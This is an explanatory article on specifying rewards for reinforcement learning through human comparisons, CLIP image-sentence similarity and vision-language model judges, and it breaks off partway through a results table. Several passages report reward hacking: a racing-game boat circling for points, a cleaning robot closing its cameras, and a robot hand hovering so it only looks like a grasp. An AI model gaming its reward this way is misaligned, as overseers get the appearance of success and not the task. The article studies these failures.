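# Specifying rewards for AI systems in natural language and images

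## What is a reward function, and what does a preference comparison leave unsaid?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The reward function is the rule that produces the score, and the system learns whatever behaviour scores highest. Engineers have traditionally written this rule as a formula or had a computer infer it from hundreds or thousands of human choices between two examples of behaviour. Newer methods derive the rule from words and pictures, such as a sentence describing the goal, a photograph of the finished job, a list of grading criteria, or a spoken complaint about the last attempt.

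*Asking Easy Questions* by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) uses the example of a household robot that clears plates from a kitchen table. At each moment the robot is in some state (the position of its arm, the position of the plates, the view from its camera) and takes an action, such as a small movement of the arm. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded attempt, from the first movement to the last, which a person can watch as a video. The reward function gives a number to each step, say +10 when a plate reaches the sink and −0.1 for every second, and these numbers add up to a total for the trajectory. Training consists of running the policy, totalling the reward, adjusting the policy so that the actions behind the higher totals become more likely, and repeating this a great many times.

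The formula above has no term for wine glasses. A robot that knocks two of them over on its way to the sink loses no points, and it gains 0.3 if going straight through them saves three seconds. An engineer can add a penalty for broken glass, but must also decide how close to the glasses the arm may pass, how fast it should move, and what the robot should do if it drops a plate. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the right answers differ from one household to the next.

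### When the number and the wish come apart

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward used in training and what the person wants. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a usable test, which is whether the reward ranks outcomes in the same order as the person's real objective would. The plate reward fails this test because it ranks the fast robot that broke glasses above the slow one that didn't.

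A misspecified reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy gains a high score by exploiting the misspecification without doing what the person wanted. The flaw may do no visible harm for a long time, until more intensive training makes the policy capable enough to reach the situations where exploiting it raises the score.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Training instead produced a boat that circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human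 players without needing to finish the course.

A reward function can also go wrong because its inputs are limited. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells a 2016 thought experiment by Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by closing its cameras. The reward depends on images of the room rather than the state of the room itself, which is what the owner cares about, and any reward computed from images has a similar gap.

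The same paper mentions that Pan and colleagues sorted misspecified rewards into three types in 2022. In the kitchen, a misweighted reward would include the right factors but give them the wrong weights, for example by counting speed too much against breakage. An ontological error would reward a stand-in for the thing wanted, such as a clean camera image instead of a clean table. A scope error would measure the right thing over too small an area, for example by counting glasses broken on the table but not those broken on the floor.

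### Learning the reward from choices

People who could never write the formula for a good backflip can usually recognise one. Preference learning relies on this. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. Its modern form comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind that made it work with deep neural networks. The procedure goes like this:

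1. The policy acts in its environment, at first more or less at random, and the computer cuts clips of one to two seconds from its trajectories.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. The person may also mark them as equally good, or as impossible to compare, in which case the computer leaves the pair out.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign numbers to behaviour so that its totals agree with the choices collected so far.
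4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on those numbers. The changed policy supplies fresh clips for step 2.

The third step needs a link between numbers and choices, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the total reward of clip A and r(B) that of clip B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

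Suppose the reward model currently gives A a total of 5 and B a total of 3. Then r(B) − r(A) is −2, and 1/(1 + exp(−2)) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 88% of the time. If the totals were equal, the prediction would be 50%. Elo ratings in chess convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in the same way.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give the choices people made the highest possible probability. The usual penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B, so a surprising answer changes the reward model much more than an expected one. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, however different the clips are. This lowers the predicted probability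 of A from 0.88 to about 0.84.

Totals of 105 and 103 would have given the same 0.88. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. They also show that when the formula does not suit the data, fitting returns the closest pattern of preferences that scores can express. This happens, for example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce those choices.

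Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and the experiments with human feedback used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. With 700 comparisons per task, the policies came close to ones trained on the true reward in a set of eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which no reward function existed. They judged the 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, and that writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and produced an uglier flip.

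Comparisons have since become the standard way to train language models on human judgement. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise choices.

### How much one choice can carry

The bandwidth of a piece of human input is the amount of information it carries about the reward the person has in mind. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) state in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* that a pairwise comparison therefore contains at most one bit.

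Suppose the plate robot's owner cares about five things (speed, distance from the glasses, height of the arm, noise, and tilt of the plate), and each can have one of four weights in the reward. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 candidate rewards. Each choice between two clips has two possible answers, so nine choices can produce only 2⁹ = 512 patterns of answers, and some candidates would have to share a pattern. Ten choices can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024, just enough for each candidate to have its own. So even a person who never errs, shown perfectly chosen clips, must answer at least ten times to be sure of identifying the right reward.

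A person's answer to a comparison between two options usually carries less than one bit of information. Bıyık and colleagues compute the information in a question as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the uncertainty the person would have even knowing their own taste. Their example is a robot that might move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. An accurate answer to whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would cut the range in half, but people can't see the difference between the two clips, so their answer is close to a coin toss and carries almost no information.

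The Bradley–Terry formula quantifies the loss. If half the candidate rewards favour A by 2 points and half favour B by 2 points, the person's choice matches their own reward only 88 percent of the time, and the information in each answer drops from 1 bit to about 0.47. Identifying one reward among 1,024 with any confidence then takes more than twenty such answers. OpenAI said the backflip needed "900 bits of feedback", which is best read as an upper limit.

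Some formats can convey more than the one bit of a two-way choice. Adding a third button for "equally good" raises the maximum to 1.58 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3). A ranking of four clips has 24 possible orders and can convey about 4.6 bits, though Kaufmann and colleagues warn that rankings are more tiring to give. For early versions of its Claude models, Anthropic had people answer on an eight-point scale, which can convey up to 3 bits. According to Lambert, however, the usual practice is to reduce such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the extra information.

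The time each answer takes also matters. Someone who makes a choice every four seconds supplies up to fifteen bits a minute, so a sentence that takes twenty seconds to write must be worth more than five comparisons to convey information faster. It may well be worth that much. In *LILO* (2025), a study of optimisation guided by written feedback, one message could outperform as many as eight to sixteen comparisons, most clearly in the early rounds.

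### The missing reason

A preference comparison carries little information, and it also leaves out the reason for the choice. Suppose the owner of the plate robot sees two clips. In the first, the arm moves slowly and stays well clear of the glasses. In the second, it moves fast and passes close to them. The owner picks the first, perhaps because fast arms are frightening, or perhaps because the glasses were a wedding present. The recorded answer is the same either way, so a reward model fitted to it may reward slowness, distance, or some mixture of the two. If slowness and distance always occur together in the clips, even a thousand more comparisons of this kind won't show which one matters to the owner.

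In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how badly learning a reward from comparisons can go. They took three simulated tasks with known true rewards, generated 52,326 comparisons by computer for each reward model, and trained policies on the learned rewards. They used the true reward to decide every comparison, so human carelessness played no part.

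| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding task is the clearest example. A good reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in any direction. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so a rule that rewards the spoon for being farther back fitted the choices just as well. The two rules diverge during training because the second gives a higher reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The training algorithm was not at fault, since the bad policy it found scored 277 under the learned reward, compared with 124 for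 the good policy. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129.

Comparisons can still help in such cases. If a person compares a clip of the spoon behind the head with one of the spoon at the mouth, their answer will correct the reward. Tien and colleagues therefore recommend collecting comparisons during training. Christiano and colleagues had seen the same need earlier, when they gathered all their comparisons at the start and one policy for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. But the correction comes only after the policy has made the mistake and a person has noticed it. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between it and the camera, and the person did not notice because this looked like a grasp on video.

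A person can give the reason directly in words. Yang and colleagues use the example "move farther from the stove", which someone can say after watching a single clip. It names the feature that matters and the direction in which to change it. Somebody who mentions the stove, and not the speed, also presumably cares more about the stove. The sentence still leaves open how far to move and whether a detour through the glasses would be acceptable. A description is underspecified if several behaviours satisfy it and some of them are unwanted, which is true of most everyday sentences. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) accepts that language conveys a lot per evaluation, but calls the step from language to a reward model a challenging inverse problem, made harder by imprecise speech and cultural differences in how people use words.

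### From choices to words

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research agenda, mostly from DeepMind, for learning a reward model from a user's feedback and then training a policy on it. They wanted to separate what to achieve from how to achieve it, so that people could inspect and correct the goal on its own. Comparisons were one of several forms of feedback they considered. To illustrate the advantage of language, they noted that it is much easier to say you would like coffee every morning at eight than to make it yourself at eight for several days while a machine watches.

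They argued mainly that because people normally give feedback in language, software that could translate it into training data for a reward model would save them a great deal of work. They also hoped that a reward model built around language would generalise more predictably to new situations and be easier to inspect. In addition, a written instruction reaches the system through a separate channel, which is harder to fake than something the robot sees in its surroundings.

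Another point in the agenda is more relevant to the spoon. To prevent a disaster, a user has to be able to mark an outcome as bad before it happens. Realistic videos of events that have never occurred are hard to produce, but it is easy to describe such events in a sentence. People learn about many dangers from stories, without seeing them.

Leike and colleagues presented these hopes as directions to explore. They warned that a reward model's internal workings would not match short phrases by default, and that training it to explain itself might yield rationalisations. Linking words to images was also a practical obstacle. To reward "farther from the stove", a computer must connect the word "stove" to a patch of pixels, which in 2018 generally meant collecting labelled examples for the task.

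Large pretrained models have since removed much of that obstacle. A large language model learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and can then follow instructions, answer questions and write computer code. A vision-language model, or VLM, takes in images or video as well as text. CLIP, a simple early VLM that OpenAI released in 2021, has one neural network for images and another for sentences. Each turns its input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained the networks on about 400 million captioned images so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption, but not those of other captions. The angle between two vectors measures how well a sentence fits a picture. Many later VLMs join an image network to a language model and can answer questions about a video in sentences. Engineers often use such models zero-shot,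 meaning without training examples for the task.

These models can turn words and images into a reward in several ways. In the most direct, the reward is the similarity between a camera image and either a sentence or a picture of the goal. A VLM can also judge how far an attempt got, with or without extra training on recordings of robots succeeding and failing. A language model can turn a description into reward code, which runs like a hand-written formula. It can also grade text output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Finally, a person can comment on attempts as they happen, and software can infer the underlying reward from the person's corrections and reasons.

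## Can a reward be the similarity between an image and a sentence?

The most direct way to reward a robot for doing what a sentence describes is to film the robot and use CLIP's score for how well the sentence fits the picture. Several groups tried this in 2022 and 2023. It worked surprisingly well for still poses and poorly for most other things. In 2026 research, it appears mostly as a baseline or as one component of a larger method.

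Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the plainest version, which they named VLM-RM. They wanted a simulated humanoid robot to kneel and had no reward function for kneeling, so they wrote "a humanoid robot kneeling" and defined the reward as

R = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

Here g is CLIP's vector for the sentence and s is its vector for a picture of the robot's current state. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and the bars mean a vector's length. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training then runs in a loop:

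1. CLIP's language network encodes the sentence. It does this only once, because the sentence never changes.
2. The policy acts in the simulator, which draws a picture of each new state. The computer stores these steps without a reward.
3. When enough steps have piled up (3,200 in the humanoid experiments), CLIP's image network encodes their pictures in one batch. The computer attaches the cosine to each step as its reward.
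4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy from the rewarded steps, and the loop returns to step 2.

With this reward, a person only writes a phrase of four or five words, and nobody has to watch clips during training. Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons to train a backflip.

The researchers first tried two standard exercises. In CartPole, the policy moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The exercise normally ends when the pole falls, so a policy that earns any positive reward gets more of it by keeping the pole up longer, whatever the sentence. To rule this out, the researchers removed the early ending, and the policy still learned to balance the pole. In MountainCar, a car has to climb a hill. Training failed with the default, very schematic graphics, but succeeded every time at most settings once the researchers put realistic textures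 on the hill and the car. They attribute this to CLIP having learned from few images that look like a bare diagram.

### Removing the background with a second sentence

The cosine takes in everything in the picture. An unusual floor or an odd camera angle can lower the score of a robot that is kneeling perfectly well. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed a correction called goal-baseline regularisation, which uses a second sentence to describe the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". The reward becomes

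R = 1 − ½ ‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

The vectors g and s are the same as before, but scaled to length 1. The vector b represents the baseline sentence and is also scaled to length 1. The point proj(s) is the nearest point to s on the straight line through b and g. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0, the formula gives the plain cosine again. At α = 1, the picture affects the result only through its position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling".

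A small example shows the effect, using vectors of three numbers where CLIP's have hundreds. Let b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The third number stands for something that neither sentence mentions, such as the background. A picture of a kneeling robot against a very odd background has s = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). A picture of a robot that isn't kneeling, against a less odd background, has s = (0.86, 0, 0.51).

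| Picture | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, very odd background | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Not kneeling, less odd background | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The plain cosine is higher for the picture of the robot that isn't kneeling. With α = 1, the kneeling picture moves to its nearest point on the line, (0.84, 0.48, 0), which is 80% of the way from b to g. The squared distance from that point to g is 0.016, so the picture scores 1 − 0.016/2 ≈ 0.99. The other picture moves to a point 7% of the way from b to g and scores 0.83.

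At full strength, the method also discards relevant details that lie off the line, so the researchers treated α as a setting to tune. Their evidence for the method is mixed. The method made the MountainCar reward rise more smoothly towards the summit, and on the kneeling task it brought the scores closer to human labels, mostly for the smaller CLIP models. On the humanoid tasks that had failed without it, α = 0.2 made no clear difference and higher values made the results worse.

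### Eight poses from eight sentences

The main experiment used the plain cosine, with a separate policy for each pose. Each training run lasted 10 million steps. The sentences below are the first the researchers tried.

| Sentence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
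| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

These percentages come from one rater, an author of the paper, who watched 100 trajectories per task and counted a trajectory as a success if the robot was in the right pose for at least half of it. The rater had written criteria (kneeling required both knees on the floor, and hands that touched without crossing did not count as crossed arms), but the paper calls the procedure very basic and possibly biased, and its authors put the videos online for others to judge. All 100 trajectories for each task came from one policy, the one with the highest CLIP reward across four training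 runs. So "100%" means that the best policy knelt reliably, not that every training run produced a policy that kneels.

Even so, getting a robot to do the splits from a single sentence was a striking result in 2023. The method had more trouble with other poses. A robot with its arms crossed or its hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing, and the researchers suspected that CLIP's scores could not distinguish such similar poses. Standing on one leg may have been physically impossible because the simulated robot has round feet. The researchers did not test either explanation separately, but rewording the sentences and adjusting the training brought no major improvement.

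The success rate also depended on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the kneeling policy succeeded in 36% of trajectories. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Changing the colour of the floor doesn't make the kneeling physically better or worse, so a reward that depends this much on appearance is measuring something other than kneeling. The cleaning robot that closes its cameras exploits the same gap between how a scene looks and its physical state, though nobody was exploiting it here.

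### Bigger models, better rewards

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task with four sizes of CLIP. The three smaller models produced no successes, while the largest one then publicly available had a 100% success rate. But the scores had improved gradually with size, as measured by EPIC distance, which compares how closely two reward functions agree without training a policy. A reward can apparently improve steadily as models get larger before a policy can learn anything from it, so it is hard to predict from the scores alone when training will start to work.

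Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, found a similar trend at Google DeepMind with a somewhat different reward. Instead of using the similarity directly, they compared the picture with the goal sentence and with a set of sentences describing other goals, and turned the similarities into a probability:

p(goal) = exp(sim(goal)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(each goal)/τ)

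The sum runs over all the sentences, and the number τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect p. The policy received a reward of 1 if p exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose τ is 0.01, and a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with "lift the ball" and of 0.25 and 0.24 with two other goals. Then p is about 0.99. If one of the other goals also scored 0.30, p would drop to about 0.50, because the picture would match both goals equally well. A background that raises every similarity by the same amount has no effect on p. The method requires a list of goals that are possible in that environment.

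The team trained policies to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. They used the true reward only to evaluate the policies, not to train them. Enlarging the CLIP model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate on recorded attempts in the house, and policies trained on the more accurate reward also did better on goals they had not practised.

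For the phone tasks, "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because captions on the internet describe what a picture shows and are seldom commands. Someone writing a reward for CLIP has to write a caption for the finished task, which is not how people usually ask for things.

Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking. The true reward lagged behind the CLIP reward, but both kept rising throughout training. This is encouraging, but the boat in CoastRunners shows that whether a policy hacks its reward depends on what it finds with more training.

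Rocamonde and colleagues expected better models to fix many of the failures they saw, but not the problem of an underspecified sentence. If the plate robot's owner wrote "a clean kitchen table", a model that matched images to sentences perfectly would still give full marks to a clean table with broken wine glasses on the floor beside it. The researchers recommended independently monitoring policies trained on these rewards, and specifying complex tasks through a dialogue with the user instead of one sentence.

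### A photograph or a video as the goal

A picture of the finished job can replace the sentence in the formula. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) tried this before the humanoid experiments, in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, using a simulated kitchen where a robot arm opens cabinets and a microwave and turns knobs. They described each goal in four ways, with a photo from the same kitchen, an image from the internet, a hand-drawn sketch, and a sentence. They mainly tested whether they could use the similarity to pick out the recorded frames in which the robot had reached the goal.

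They got their best results by comparing changes. They subtracted the vector of the robot's first frame from that of its current frame, did the same with pictures of the microwave closed and open, and measured how well the two differences matched. This removes much of what stays constant in the scene, which is also what the baseline sentence is for.

Photos from the same kitchen worked better than internet images or drawings. They are also the least convenient, because someone usually has to do the task before photographing the result, such as opening the microwave, and then the robot is no longer needed for it. A photo also specifies details that the user doesn't care about. A picture of a cleared table includes the afternoon light and the position of the chairs, with no indication that these are irrelevant.

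A still image can't show how to do something, so *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses video. It relies on a model trained on short videos of people doing everyday things, paired with descriptions. The model turns the video of a robot's whole attempt into one vector and the task description, which can be a sentence or a single demonstration video, into another. The robot's only reward is the dot product of the two vectors, given at the end of the attempt.

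The demonstration does not have to show a robot. The researchers used a phone video of a person opening a fridge, and stock animations of a hand pressing a button and opening a drawer. Policies trained only on these rewards did two to three times as well as policies from two established methods of learning from demonstrations. Each of those methods had one demonstration and, unlike RoboCLIP, direct access to the simulator's exact state. The researchers could also edit a demonstration with words. They took the vector for a video of a robot pushing a button, subtracted the one for "red button" and added the one for "green drawer", which gave a usable reward for closing a drawer.

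A video carries far more information than a sentence, and some of it is irrelevant to the task. In one demonstration, a robot arm opened a hinged cabinet with a flashy twirl of the wrist. The policy trained on it copied the twirl, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. On harder tasks, the robot often approached the right object but failed to finish until the researchers trained it further on a demonstration that included the actions. They also chose the best version of each policy using the true reward, which would not be available in a real kitchen.

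### Why plain similarity gave way

Sontakke and colleagues also tried CLIP on the final image of each attempt, but it gave no useful signal. Later work found three main reasons why similarity scores make poor rewards outside the easy cases.

The scores are noisy. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plotted the CLIP reward along an expert's successful attempt to press a button and found that it did not rise steadily as the arm got closer. They then trained policies on the CLIP reward in Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In the window-closing task, the arm moved near the window but never touched the handle. In the door-opening task, it moved to where the gripper would be after the door had opened, again without touching anything.

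*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity scores more systematically, using models given extra training on expert play in three games. The researchers took attempts that matched their instructions and broke the match, for example by running the attempt backwards, cutting it short, or putting "do not" in front of the instruction. The scores stayed high, so adding "without breaking the glasses" to the sentence may not lower the reward for breaking them. Policies trained with these rewards often did worse than ones that received only a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Simulated false positives, meaning high rewards for failed attempts, did more damage than missed successes.

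Single pictures also have no sense of time. The reward for "running" is highest in whichever frame looks most like running, so a policy can do best by holding that pose. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, added several kinds of visual reward to the ordinary rewards of a set of humanoid tasks. The returns below are averages over three training runs, out of a possible 1,000:

| Task | Ordinary reward only | With single-image similarity (VLM-RM) | With MVR's video reward |
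|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 648 | 15 | 749 |
| Stairs | 283 | 45 | 209 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 919 |
| Balance (simple version) | 257 | 654 | 300 |

Adding image similarity to the reward ruined running but helped with standing and balancing, which fits the idea that image similarity rewards poses. The MVR reward compares the sentence with videos from several viewpoints, and it shrinks as the policy becomes more like its own best attempts. The comparison with VLM-RM is a little unfair to VLM-RM, because Luo and colleagues used the second-largest of the four CLIP models, and kneeling had failed completely with a model of that size in 2023.

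Choi, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Subgoals as Compass*, used the largest. Their policy had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It learned nothing useful from similarity with a description of the goal, or from the sum of the similarities with descriptions of the intermediate stages. They then split an expert's attempt into 20 ordered stages, gave CLIP two labelled pictures of each, and gave higher rewards for pictures that resembled later stages. With this method, success was nearly perfect within a million steps. Some of the failure with descriptions may be MountainCar's problem again, since a grid world looks nothing like a photograph. But the same method could not teach a humanoid to get up from the floor.

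The third weakness is that the vectors represent spatial detail poorly. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) encoded pictures of five Meta-World tasks from three camera positions. The vectors clustered by camera rather than by task, so moving the camera changed them more than replacing a drawer with a door. Their remedy includes further training on 500 images and a method adapted from goal-baseline regularisation. The adapted method projects the picture's vector onto the direction from a starting picture to a goal picture.

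The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes image-sentence similarity scores as a semantic prior, not a calibrated reward. A score indicates roughly what a picture is about, but 0.30 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of progress on the task. Newer methods train models to measure progress directly. *RoboReward* (2026) uses vision-language models to grade the progress shown in a video of an attempt from 1 to 5, and *Robometer* (2026) trains one on frame-by-frame progress and on comparisons between attempts.

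CLIP still has one clear advantage, speed. *Reward-Zero* (2026) uses it for an extra signal during training because a small CLIP model takes about 5 milliseconds per frame on a graphics processor, while a VLM that writes a caption takes about 2 seconds. Scoring every frame of one 10-million-step humanoid run would take about 14 hours with CLIP and more than seven months with the VLM. The CLIP signal gets noisier when the relevant objects are small or partly hidden, as they often are when a robot handles things.

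## Can a vision-language model act as the judge of an attempt?

Unlike CLIP, later VLMs can answer questions, so an engineer can give a VLM pictures from an attempt and ask how it went. The model can answer yes or no, pick the better of two pictures, rate a single attempt, put several pictures in order, or estimate what percentage of the task is complete. Researchers have tried all of these with general-purpose models not trained to give rewards, and the choice of question affects the results a good deal.

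### Did it succeed?

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) asked Flamingo, an early VLM from DeepMind, the simplest kind of question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" On videos of people doing everyday jobs, Flamingo was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and 52% of the time with four worked examples in the prompt. The team had to train it further on human labels to make it useful.

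Newer models do better, but they still make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) asked 13 models to judge, yes or no, whether each of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources had succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model gets right. Guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher.

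The models did well when they only had to notice that an object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg sits fully in its hole, none scored above 0.60. The evidence needed to judge success may fill only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. Having the best model first draw a box around the relevant area, then cropping the image to that box, raised its average by 2.3 points. A majority vote among the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, and cost about three times as much.

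Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of one strong model, Gemma 4, and found that it tended to judge attempts successful when the pictures were ambiguous. Wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. *I-FailSense* (2025) found that GPT-4o performed close to chance at noticing when a robot had done a different task from the one in the instruction. Such errors are false positives, which did more harm than missed successes in simulations by Huang and colleagues. They can also let a policy learn behaviour that only looks successful.

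Even if the yes/no answers were always correct, the reward would be sparse. The plate robot would get no reward until it had cleared the whole table, which an untrained policy almost never does by chance. To learn at a reasonable speed, it needs some reward for clearing part of the table.

### One sentence, thousands of comparisons

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, got a graded reward by putting a VLM in the place of the person who compares clips. The user writes one sentence, such as "to open the drawer", and the rest is automatic:

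1. The policy acts in a simulator, and the computer stores a picture of each state.
2. The computer picks two stored pictures at random and sends them to the VLM. It asks what each picture shows and whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal. The VLM answers in free text.
3. A second request repeats the questions and the VLM's answer, and asks for a label: 0 if the first picture is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference or the text is unsure. The computer discards pairs labelled −1.
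4. The reward model learns to score pictures so that its scores fit the labels under the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. The computer recalculates the reward of every stored step, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on them, and the cycle repeats.

In the robot-arm tasks, the VLM labelled 40 pairs for every 4,000 steps of experience, up to 20,000 pairs in total. At four seconds a pair, a person would need 22 hours to label that many.

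The researchers tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks: CartPole, three robot-arm tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole), and three tasks with materials that change shape (folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water). They compared it with the text version of RoboCLIP, a VLM that scored single pictures from 0 to 1, and similarity rewards from CLIP and a related model. RL-VLM-F beat each alternative on every task where both were tested. The CLIP-style rewards solved only CartPole.

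As an intended upper bound, the researchers also ran the same procedure using the simulator's true reward to decide each comparison. RL-VLM-F matched or beat this version on every task except the cloth one. It did better at sweeping the cube, probably because the benchmark's hand-written reward includes points for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. The VLM's task description was just a sentence about the distance between the cube and the hole.

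The sentence for the water task included a side condition, "without causing too many water droplets to spill", and the trained policy delivered the glass without spilling any. This is encouraging for the owner of the wine glasses, since the similarity scores that Huang and colleagues tested hardly changed when "do not" was added. But this was a single task, and spilt water is easy to see in a still picture.

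The test conditions also favored the method. In the robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the robot invisible in the pictures, started its gripper near the object, and pointed the camera at the object. In all seven tasks, the policy received exact positions from the simulator, so only the reward depended on vision.

### Why turn the sentence back into comparisons?

VLMs are poor at giving consistent scores, which is the reason for converting a sentence into thousands of choices between two clips, even though a single choice carries less information than the sentence. When Wang and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 1 on the drawer task, most of the answers were apparently 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) reports a similar weakness. It finds that VLMs can often tell from a single picture that a task is unfinished, but have difficulty giving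 a well-calibrated estimate of its progress. A comparison avoids the problem because the VLM doesn't have to keep to the same scale from one picture to the next. It also matters less that each choice carries little information, because a VLM, unlike a person, doesn't get tired.

The labels are still noisy. Wang and colleagues found more right labels than wrong ones on every task, and accuracy generally rose as the pictures differed more in true progress. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini's labels matched the true preferences about 70% of the time on three robot-arm tasks and 81% on a fourth. If the errors are random, a label that is right 70% of the time carries only about 0.12 bits of information, compared with 0.47 bits at 88%. Ten thousand labels can make up for random errors but not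 for systematic ones, such as those that would occur if a half-open drawer always looked fully open from the camera's position.

More comparisons also cannot fill in what an underspecified sentence leaves out. When one of two pictures of a cleared table also shows a broken glass, the VLM has to guess whether the glass matters. If it rates the pictures as equally good at achieving the goal, the computer discards the pair and the reward model learns nothing from it about broken glasses.

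Errors in the labels pass into the reward model and from there into the policy. Luu and colleagues' method, PLARE, removes the middle step by training the policy directly on the comparisons. It uses a formula much like Bradley–Terry, but where the total reward of a clip would go, it puts the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the clip, added up. Training therefore makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected ones. The experiments used a fixed collection of 2,500 recorded attempts, about half of them successful, and these were the average success rates on the four tasks:

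| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RoboCLIP similarity | 50.0% |
| Imitating the recorded attempts | 51.9% |
| CLIP similarity | 59.5% |
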